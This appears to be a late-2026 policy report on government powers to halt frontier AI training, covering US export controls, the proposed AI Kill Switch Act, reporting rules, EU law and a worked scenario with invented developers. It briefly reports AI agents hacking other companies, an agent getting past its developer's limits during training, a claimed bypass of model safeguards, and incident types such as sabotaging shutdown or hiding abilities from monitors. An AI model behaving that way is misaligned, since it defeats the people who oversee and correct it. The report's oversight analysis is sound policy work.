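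Fear of punishment is harder to overcome. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that few systems succeed both at learning from incidents and at holding companies accountable, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Herbosch suggests a "safe harbor" that would protect AI companies from sanctions for incidents they report.

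Even with a safe harbour from fines, developers would still fear a stop order, which could cost them far more. If a government used incident reports to decide whose training to stop, developers would have a strong reason to interpret the duty to report as narrowly as possible. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability. A government preparing for a halt could follow that advice by compiling its list of training runs from routine notices, which every large developer would have to file whether or not anything had gone wrong.

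## US federal powers to order a stop and the AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal statute expressly lets the government stop a training run, so officials would have to adapt a power that Congress created for something else. The Commerce Department adapted one in June 2026, when it used export controls to cut off access to two finished models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House the next month, would create a power designed for AI, though one aimed mostly at models already running.

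### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours because, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

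The suspension lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

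Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the order was justified. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. If so, the government acted on a cloud provider's tip rather than a legally required report.

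Commerce could act this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says such letters have been used fairly regularly against chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

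The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also cited its statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

A harder problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on many of its answers. The Harvard essay disputes this because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as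 this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce. He thinks individual answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might be controlled technology. But the letter named the models, and his argument would support a ban on those answers better than a ban on a whole model.

### Why the same letter would not stop training

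Anthropic could have obeyed the June letter and kept training, because nothing is exported when American staff train a model in an American data centre and nobody abroad receives it.

Commerce would have more influence over a company with many foreign researchers. Model weights fit export law much better than chatbot answers do, so Commerce could require a licence before foreign employees worked with the weights of an unfinished model. Rozenshtein points out that this requirement might exclude some of the people needed to fix whatever worried the government. It would also slow the project, but the company could continue with citizens and permanent residents.

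The export-control power is stronger when an American developer trains abroad. The company has to send code to the foreign site, which is an export in the ordinary sense, so a licence requirement could block a run in a foreign data centre before it started. If the code and weights were already there, the requirement would come too late to stop that transfer, although it might cover later ones.

Commerce could also use a licence requirement as a bargaining tool. Anthropic made security commitments before it got its models back, and Commerce might ask another company to pause training in a similar exchange. As with an EU sales restriction, a court might object if the real purpose was to stop training.

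### Emergency powers, defence production and the courts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department already uses it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. The president could perhaps similarly stop American companies from renting chips to a foreign developer. IEEPA is a poor fit for stopping an American company from training on its own chips, because the threat must come at least substantially from outside the country.

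IEEPA also has an exemption for "informational materials", known as the Berman Amendment. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the June order and argued that Fable and its outputs qualify for this kind of protection. The argument would be weaker against an order to halt training, because nobody has published or exchanged anything at that stage. Harvard Law Review adds that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of Commerce's immediate letter.

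The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Biden used to require reports, also gives the president some control over who uses a computing cluster. Section 101 lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence. The president could order a cloud company to give 100,000 chips to military work, and a training run on those chips would have to stop or move. Unlike the powers in IEEPA, this one applies to purely domestic companies, including those that own their data centres.

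A halt, however, would leave the chips idle, or at least keep them off frontier training. An allocation that served no defence project would look like a disguised ban. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and a developer would surely cite that case. The government could again argue that preventing an attack with a dangerous model is national defence. It would also need Congress to extend the DPA beyond 11 December.

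Federal judges can also act quickly, since a temporary restraining order can take effect the day a judge signs it. An order issued without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, which is almost exactly how long a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes on 200,000 chips. But the government has to show that the company is probably breaking some law, or about to, and no federal law prohibits training a large model. A judge could order a developer to stop its agents from hacking other companies, and might also pause a training run in which the agents were doing this. The same reasoning wouldn't justify stopping a competitor whose agents hadn't hacked anyone.

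### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach. The draft on Lieu's website, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

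The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the chips in the earlier examples would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, a little below the threshold in California's law. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the bill's threshold would double to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP without an amendment.

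To be covered, a company must also operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition excludes a company whose only large system is new, since a system launched in June 2026, for example, earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could avoid this result by treating successive models as one technology or by changing the definitions, which the bill requires it to update by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

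By the same deadline, Homeland Security would have to require each covered company to be able to:

- stop the system from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider ordering milder measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures matter because a hospital or an electricity company may depend on the system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the AI company would carry out any order itself, since the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers.

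### When Homeland Security could act

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. A forecast of danger, however well supported, would not be enough. The incident must take place outside structured testing and involve at least one of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
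- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

Only the second of these requires any harm, so the bill sets a much lower bar than California's current definition of a critical safety incident. The loss-of-control test is especially broad. One of the bill's examples is altering a restriction without permission, and a coding agent that deletes a safety check to finish its task faster has arguably done that. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a small incident wouldn't justify a long shutdown.

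Once the Secretary issued an order, the company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. None of the other federal measures discussed here requires verification of a stop.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't say when an order expires.

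Violating an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every nine hours. Over 145 days, the maximum penalty would reach $2.9 billion. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. Homeland Security would have to hold a hearing before imposing either penalty, but the attorney general could go to court sooner if a violation seemed imminent.

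One clause could weaken the duty to be ready to shut down. A violation caused by a technical defect wouldn't count if the company corrected the violation within 30 days of discovering the defect. A developer whose shutdown mechanism failed on the day of an order could argue that it had 30 days to repair the mechanism.

### Training, internal models and released weights

The bill never mentions training. The abilities it requires concern the use of a system, and the heading refers to "deployment corrections". California's vetoed SB 1047, by contrast, expressly included training in its definition of a full shutdown. The only words in the federal bill that could cover training are "shut down such technology", which it doesn't define.

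That reading could work for further training of a system already in use. The Secretary may order proportionate action that "may include" the listed steps, so the list isn't exhaustive, and it would be odd if a company had to switch off a system that had escaped control but could keep training it. The reading doesn't work for a new model that hasn't caused an incident, because the Secretary can't issue an order without one, and a model ordinarily has little opportunity to cause one during pre-training.

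Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill as covering only systems offered to outsiders, and notes that the Hugging Face breach began in a test with an unreleased model. The bill's text allows a broader reading, because serving outsiders is part of the definition of a covered company, while a covered system is defined only by computing cost. A developer covered because of a released product might therefore also have to be able to shut down its expensive internal models.

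It is also unclear whether the exclusion for tests still applies once a model escapes. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and another company's servers are not a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define.

The argument that the Secretary could shut down an internal model is stronger for reinforcement learning, because agents in training can have access to tools and the internet. The agent that got past OpenAI's limits on 20 September did so during a training run, which isn't obviously a test. If its model had cost enough to develop, the Secretary might have been able to shut it down, which would naturally have included stopping the run. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "train" to the list of activities a company must be able to stop.

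The bill would do little about models whose weights have been released. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the weights had never left servers under its control. A developer that publishes its weights can't switch off copies on other people's machines, and one that only offers them for download might not be a covered company. A large cloud company that hosts the same model could be covered if it earned enough from the model, so Homeland Security might be able to shut down the biggest hosted services while private copies kept running.

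### The argument over the bill

Lieu argues that AI systems have moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that the federal government needs clear authority to shut down dangerous systems. Moran, in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, argues for the bill as a matter of stewardship and expects AI to keep advancing. Neither presents the bill as a way to halt AI development.

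Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives the opposing case. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says OpenAI's system did roughly what it had been directed to do, and that one breach doesn't justify a compulsory kill switch. He thinks the government is very unlikely to use the law fast enough against a cyberattack, and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only the minimum the law requires, when they might otherwise have competed on safety.

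Thierer is probably right about speed in many cases. Agents can break into a company in minutes, and the Secretary would have to consult two other officials before ordering anything. But the duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism would help even if the Secretary never issued an order, because the developer could use the mechanism as soon as it noticed a problem. His worry about minimum standards also seems to apply more to a detailed safety code than to a requirement for an off switch.

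Misuse is the more serious objection, and the Fable episode gives it some support. Commerce acted against one company in a secret letter that didn't explain its concern, while the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with that company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A broad loss-of-control test could let an administration find an incident at almost any developer it disliked.

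The same episode also supports the case for a statute. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off directives. Under the bill, the Secretary would at least have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process, but it didn't ask for a power to stop training.

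On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If he has to reintroduce it, he will have more influence, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. Other AI bills from both parties could slow it down, because their backers disagree over whether federal rules should replace stricter state laws.

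### Reports that may not lead to an order

Moran had introduced a separate bill, H.R. 9477, in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department decide which models and developers pose significant risks, and would give those developers seven days to report certain events. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). There was no public sign of a vote by early December.

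The most useful part for ordering a halt is that developers would have to report dangerous capabilities as well as accidents. They would have to tell Commerce if a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or showed unprompted that it could speed up AI research in ways that threaten security. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. The duty applies to anyone who "develops or trains" a designated model, whether or not they release it, so an official could learn about a powerful internal model while its developer was still improving it.

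Commerce could demand records, seek court orders to enforce the reporting duty, and impose penalties of up to $2 million a day, but it couldn't order a developer to stop training. The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using the reports to regulate the developer that sent them or bring enforcement action against it. This protection goes further than the safe harbour that Herbosch suggests for the EU.

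An exception covers using the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The government would argue that a stop order does this, while the developer would argue that a stop order is the most drastic form of regulation. Congress would need to settle this dispute before officials relied on the reports, because a judge could otherwise exclude the best evidence for an order.

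### Voluntary reviews and the White House Accord

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The order relies on cooperation. It directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as covered frontier models. Developers may then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive them.

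A developer can also ask for an assessment of a model still under development, so officials could learn of the model before training ended. But the developer chooses whether and when to ask. The order doesn't provide for reports on the size, site or schedule of the training run.

The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence. This is narrower than the ban on licensing requirements that Washington Technology describes, because it does not affect licences under other laws. Commerce could therefore impose one on Fable less than two weeks later. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order builds significant institutions even though it is voluntary. Those institutions could supply some of the technical evidence for a stop order if another law provided the power to issue one.

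A developer and the government can still disagree about the results of voluntary testing. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, and the government still ordered the company to suspend access.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or testing method.

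A board committee that learned of a dangerous result during training could decide to pause, but the published commitments don't include pausing or telling the government. Nvidia's signature might have mattered more if the accord had covered chips, since Nvidia knows where it has sent a large share of them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

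| Requirement | Existing federal powers | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Order 14409 and the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the training runs | A new DPA survey, if Congress renews the Act | Incident reports only | Some dangerous models, without dates or sites | Models that developers volunteer |
| Know where the chips are | The same survey | No | No | No |
| Have legal power to stop | Strong for exports, doubtful for domestic training | Running systems after an incident; some training, arguably | No | No |
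| Be able to cut off compute | Perhaps, by reallocating chips | Developers must be able to switch off their own systems | No | No |
| Check that the stop holds | Possible DPA inspections | Compulsory verification | Records relevant to the reporting duty | Auditors the companies work with |
| Reach abroad | Exports and foreign customers | Investigations where the law allows | Investigations where the law allows | No |

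### What an official would need to know first

Commerce could write to Anthropic in June because it knew the names of both models and the company that ran them. For an unreleased model, it would need another source for that information. It would also have to know whether the company was training abroad and which foreign nationals could handle the weights. Executive Order 14110 required reports on who owned and held the weights, but no current federal rule does.

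To make an allocation under the Defense Production Act (DPA), officials need to know the cluster's address, its owner and the customer using it. The cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 would have supplied the address and owner, and a cloud provider's customer records would identify the customer. Without these details, officials might take chips away from another workload, such as a weather model, while the training run continues.

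Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would need evidence of an incident, proof that the system and company were covered, and a list of the essential services that depended on the system. A compute figure like the one in the EU notice would help show that development had cost more than $100 million. Officials could get evidence of an incident from the developer's report, but the developer would have up to 15 days to send it. None of the reporting rules requires developers to say which hospitals or power companies use a model.

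A judge considering a restraining order would want evidence that the company was breaking the law and that waiting would cause serious harm. Whether waiting was safe could depend on when the training run was due to end, and the federal government has no routine way to learn that date. Officials could subpoena it once they knew which company to ask, but on the largest clusters the run might finish before the company answered.

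## What would happen if a halt were ordered under these rules

To stop every large training run at once, officials would have to use all of these laws together. Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 the United States and the European Union announce that every AI training run that has passed 10^25 FLOP, or will pass it if it continues, must stop that morning. Neither has passed a new law, so officials have only the powers and information they had the day before.

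Three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have such runs under way. As in the earlier examples, each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | American company that sells in the EU | Singaporean company that plans to sell in the EU next year | Californian laboratory with no products |
| Chips | 120,000 in its own Texas data centre | 20,000 rented from a Malaysian cloud company | 20,000 rented from an American cloud company in Ohio |
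| Planned compute | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Start of training | 23 November | 9 November | 16 November |
| Compute used by 7 December | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| End of training | 10 January | 22 December | 27 January |

Alder and Birch intend to release their models. Cedar is training an internal model to help its own researchers and will never release it.

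### Alder: a known company with its own data centre

The European Commission probably knows about Alder's run, because Alder intends to release the model in the EU. If Alder estimated the compute while reserving chips in the summer, the AI Office has had Alder's notice for months. If Alder finished the estimate on the morning training began, the notice is due on the day of the halt.

The notice gives a figure of 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP and a method of calculation, but no site or dates. The US government has nothing comparable. California receives Alder's quarterly summaries on internal use, which don't have to mention a model still in training. The Commission could share the notice with American officials, but might first need a confidentiality agreement with them.

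No register lists the Texas data centre, but it would be hard to hide. An appendix to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts the power draw of one Nvidia H100 at 700 watts and notes that satellites can detect large data centres, their substations and their waste heat. At that rate, Alder's chips draw 84 megawatts before cooling. Officials could probably find the building within a day or two.

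Ordering Alder to stop is harder. The Commission can restrict sales of Alder's existing models, perhaps within days, but Alder could accept the restriction and keep training, because the AI Act excludes development before release. The president could try to reassign Alder's chips to defence work under the Defense Production Act (DPA). That power expires on Friday unless Congress renews it, and a court might block an order whose real purpose was to leave the chips idle.

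Only Alder has both the means and the authority to switch off the cluster. Its electricity supplier also has the means, but none of these rules requires the supplier to use them.

Compliance would be easier to check if Alder shut down the whole site, because the supplier's meter would show the fall in power. If Alder instead kept the chips running and said they were now serving customers, the meter would show little change. Until Friday, federal inspectors might be able to enter the site under the DPA. The Commission could ask to compare copies of the model made a few weeks apart, although its right to see an unreleased model is uncertain.

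Alder might stop anyway, because it earns money in Europe and two powerful governments want it to stop. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable within hours of receiving a letter with a doubtful legal basis. But Anthropic lost the use of two finished models for 18 days, whereas Alder could lose its position in the industry during a long halt, so Alder would have more reason to go to court.

### Birch: a foreign developer on foreign chips

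The Commission may also know about Birch, because the duty to notify depends on where a company intends to sell. Birch's notice would give its compute as 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and need not mention Malaysia. If Birch did not intend to sell in Europe, neither the EU nor the United States would have received a report.

The Malaysian cloud company knows where the chips are, and the chips' American manufacturer probably knows who first bought them. MIRI's draft treaty proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, then comparing them with the chips owners declare. Commerce could try to collect such records from American manufacturers through a DPA survey, but it has four days left to send one.

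The Commission's main power over Birch is to keep its future model out of the EU. If the AI Office requests information on 7 December and allows two weeks, the answers arrive the day before training ends. The American powers suit this case even less, since Birch isn't American and its training takes place outside the United States. Malaysia could perhaps order the cloud company to disconnect Birch, but Malaysia isn't part of the halt.

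The United States has some influence over the supply of chips. Commerce could require a licence for further shipments to the Malaysian company, which might then decide that Birch wasn't worth keeping as a customer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international system based on the same incentive, in which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. The licensing threat would have to work quickly, because Birch needs only 15 more days.

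If the cloud company did disconnect Birch, the company's records would be the only evidence that training had not resumed, and neither government could compel it to produce them.

Birch's model is smaller than Alder's, so letting its training finish wouldn't by itself defeat the halt. Larger foreign developers would be a bigger problem. In its 2025 draft treaty, MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by the United States and the EU would leave China free to continue, so it might not gain much more than six months.

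### Cedar: an internal model nobody has reported

No government has a report of Cedar's run. Cedar doesn't plan to sell the model in the EU, so it has no duty to notify the Commission. The run is also too small for California's law, which applies starting at 10^26 FLOP. An employee could tell the authorities about the run, but Cedar hasn't broken any law by training the model.

The American cloud company knows which chips Cedar uses and could estimate the compute from Cedar's bills. But it has no duty to tell the government, and officials don't know to ask about Cedar. They could ask every large cloud company which customers have enough connected chips to pass 10^25 FLOP. Four providers dominate the American market, so officials could cover much of it with a few calls on the first morning, though smaller providers would take longer.

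Once officials find Cedar, it is the easiest of the three to stop. Its provider can disconnect it within hours and, unlike Alder, wouldn't lose a model of its own by complying. The provider might want a legal order to protect it from a breach-of-contract claim. Until Friday, the president could direct the provider to give those 20,000 chips to defence work, with the same legal risk as in Alder's case.

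The provider's records would show whether Cedar came back, but not whether it had copied its unfinished model to a foreign provider. Copying the model might take little more than an hour. Commerce could send Cedar a letter, effective immediately, requiring a licence to export the model, but only if it already knew about Cedar.

If Cedar had bought its chips, there would be no provider to ask. Officials would have to pick out a 14-megawatt site among many ordinary data centres, or hope that an employee came forward.

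### The rules against the six requirements

The table compares the rules as they stand on 7 December. "Partly" means a rule helps with some developers or some of the information.

| Status | Rule | Know the runs | Know the chips | Order a stop | Cut off compute | Check the stop | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | EU duty to notify | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
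| In force | EU powers over providers | Partly, on request | Partly, on request | Sales; training doubtful | No | Partly | Partly |
| In force | California's SB 53 | Hints only | No | No | No | Partly, through staff | No |
| In force | US export controls | No | No | Exports only | No | No | Partly |
| In force until 11 December | Defense Production Act | Partly, by survey | Partly, by survey | Doubtful | Doubtful | Partly, by inspection | No |
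| Enacted, not yet in force | New York and Illinois laws | Developers' names | No | No | No | Partly, by audit in Illinois | No |
| Revoked | Executive Order 14110 reports | Above 10^26 FLOP | Largest clusters | No | No | No | Partly |
| Vetoed | California's SB 1047 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly, by audit | No |
| Proposed | Commerce's cloud rule | Partly, foreign customers | No | Only in hacking cases | Only in hacking cases | Partly | Partly |
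| Proposed | Remote Access Security Act | No | No | Foreign access only | Partly | No | Partly |
| Proposed | AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents only | No | After an incident | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Proposed | AI Incident Reporting Act | Some dangerous models | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Proposed | California's November plans | Partly | No | In an emergency | Partly | Partly | No |

None of the rules in force fully meets any of the six requirements. Combining the rules doesn't fill the gaps, because those that partly meet a requirement often apply to different companies. For example, the Commission can learn of Birch's training run but has no way to disconnect the chips Birch uses. Cedar's provider could disconnect Cedar's chips, but no government knows of a reason to ask it to.

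### The same morning with the American reports

Suppose Executive Order 14110 is still in force, Commerce has completed its quarterly reporting rule, and the rule on cloud customers is in force too.

Commerce would know much more about Alder. If Alder had already planned its run by 15 October, that day's notice would have had to include the run. If Commerce sent its questions a week later, the answers would be due on 21 November, two days before training began. Officials would also have a report on the cluster, including its location if they had asked for it. Without these reports, they would need a new survey, and Commerce took 88 days to send its first one, while Alder will finish in 34 days.

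But if Alder had decided on the run on 16 October, the next notice would have been due on 15 January, five days after training ended. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) supported the quarterly rule but asked for extra reports on significant unexpected developments. It also suggested basing the reporting frequency on how long large training runs usually take. Both changes would help with a run like Alder's.

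Once a company had reported a run or a cluster, it would have to keep reporting for seven more quarters, according to Freshfields. Commerce would therefore have a fairly stable list of companies to contact, even if its list of runs was out of date.

The quarterly rule wouldn't require Cedar to report its run, which is below 10^26 FLOP. The cloud rule wouldn't cover Cedar because Cedar is an American customer. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the quarterly rule as covering cloud providers as well as developers. If the Ohio site had 150,000 networked chips, its owner might have had to report the cluster. Officials could then call the owner and ask who was using it.

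The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, requested two additions at the time that would have made Cedar easier to find: a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for workers at AI companies (Chaudhry, 2024, *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements*). Depending on its size limit, the registry could have included sites too small for the cluster report. Cedar's engineers could have used the channel to report the run.

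The extra rules would change nothing for Birch. The Malaysian company isn't an American cloud provider, so the cloud rule doesn't apply to it unless it resells an American provider's services. Birch's run is also too small to require a training report.

The American government would therefore know about one of the three runs and perhaps two of the three sites. Knowing this would save it weeks in Alder's case and perhaps days in Cedar's. It would have no new power to stop any of the runs, because the cloud rule's special measures apply only to foreign customers connected with hacking.

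### Why the thresholds differ

Cedar's run falls between the EU and US thresholds. If Executive Order 14110 had set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, Cedar would have had to report. The table shows how long 20,000 chips would take to reach each threshold.

| Training compute | Rule | What happens above it | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Developers need approval, and officials monitor the run | 21 minutes |
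| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban on further training of an existing model | 3.5 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban on training a new model | 35 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission and safety duties | 14.5 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Californian, New York and Illinois laws; revoked US order | Publication or reporting duties | 145 days |

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn observe in *Beyond FLOPs* that EU and US regulators chose different thresholds without explaining why. The Commission has said only that it doesn't yet understand the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOP well enough. Anthropic called California's higher threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

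Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. California's threshold therefore spares more small companies, but it misses runs like Cedar's.

The US government already uses lower thresholds for another purpose. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury rule, in effect since January 2025, on American investment in Chinese technology companies. The rule requires investors to report certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and bans certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An American threshold at the EU's level would therefore have a precedent.

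MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes an agreement that would make training illegal at 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors could pause those runs. Inspectors would probably also check that developers used only training methods that existed before the agreement. People could keep using older models of any size, and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

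The limit is so low mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Scaling laws predict a model's error, which is hard to translate into what the model can do, and they assume that training methods and data stay the same. MIRI therefore concludes that the limit should be well below the compute used for today's frontier models. It would be slightly below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

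MIRI also imagines an agreement taking effect in one to two years, and expects training methods to improve before then. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

More efficient training methods would also weaken the imagined halt at 10^25 FLOP. Cedar now needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model. If efficiency tripled each year, Cedar could legally train an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP after about 18 months. The two governments would have to keep lowering the threshold or, as MIRI proposes, restrict research into better training methods.

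There are good objections to MIRI's figure. It would stop projects that a small company or a well-funded university could afford, including many with no prospect of producing a dangerous model. MIRI accepts that too low a limit would waste a great deal of value, and it suggests exceptions for areas such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing. Governments would also find it hard to ban models a tenth the size of those the EU presumes to pose systemic risk.

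The other problem is enforcement, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than one of 10^26 on 100,000. To enforce the lower limit, MIRI would require every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. It admits that governments probably couldn't reliably find clusters that small.

MIRI estimates that sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster limit is consistent with the training limit. Both limits are also strict. If the same chips each ran at half of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, they would need almost 2,000 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

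A threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is more workable for a halt that has to begin on a single day, because the EU already has a list of companies and an agreed way to count training compute. MIRI's case for a lower threshold is stronger for a halt meant to last many years.

### Are reporting rules a useful start?

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sees reporting rules as the first stage of stronger regulation. Developers who have to announce a training run could later have to submit a risk assessment, and then get permission, as regulators already require for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Reports on data centres could lead to regular reports on how their chips are used, and then to inspections. Regulators would halt undeclared runs.

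In an example he gives, an auditor could check chip use without seeing the work itself by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

Alder's case supports Belfield's view. The EU already has a definition of a covered model and a method for counting compute, so officials wouldn't have to invent either when they ordered a halt. They would also have a notice from the company and staff who could understand it. If the EU required permission by then, the Commission could simply withdraw Alder's.

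The law would first have to develop further to reach a case like Cedar's, because today's EU duty doesn't cover a model its developer never intends to release. Belfield argued in September 2024 that the existing structures would create pressure to close loopholes, but Trump revoked the American order four months later. Still, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that keep the order's 10^26 threshold.

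A more modest improvement would be to ask for better information. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could disclose before a run, including the expected start and end dates, the compute, and each cluster's location, owner and capacity. Belfield argues that this would add little work because companies already have the information. If Alder's notice had included it, the AI Office would have known where the chips were and that it had 34 days.

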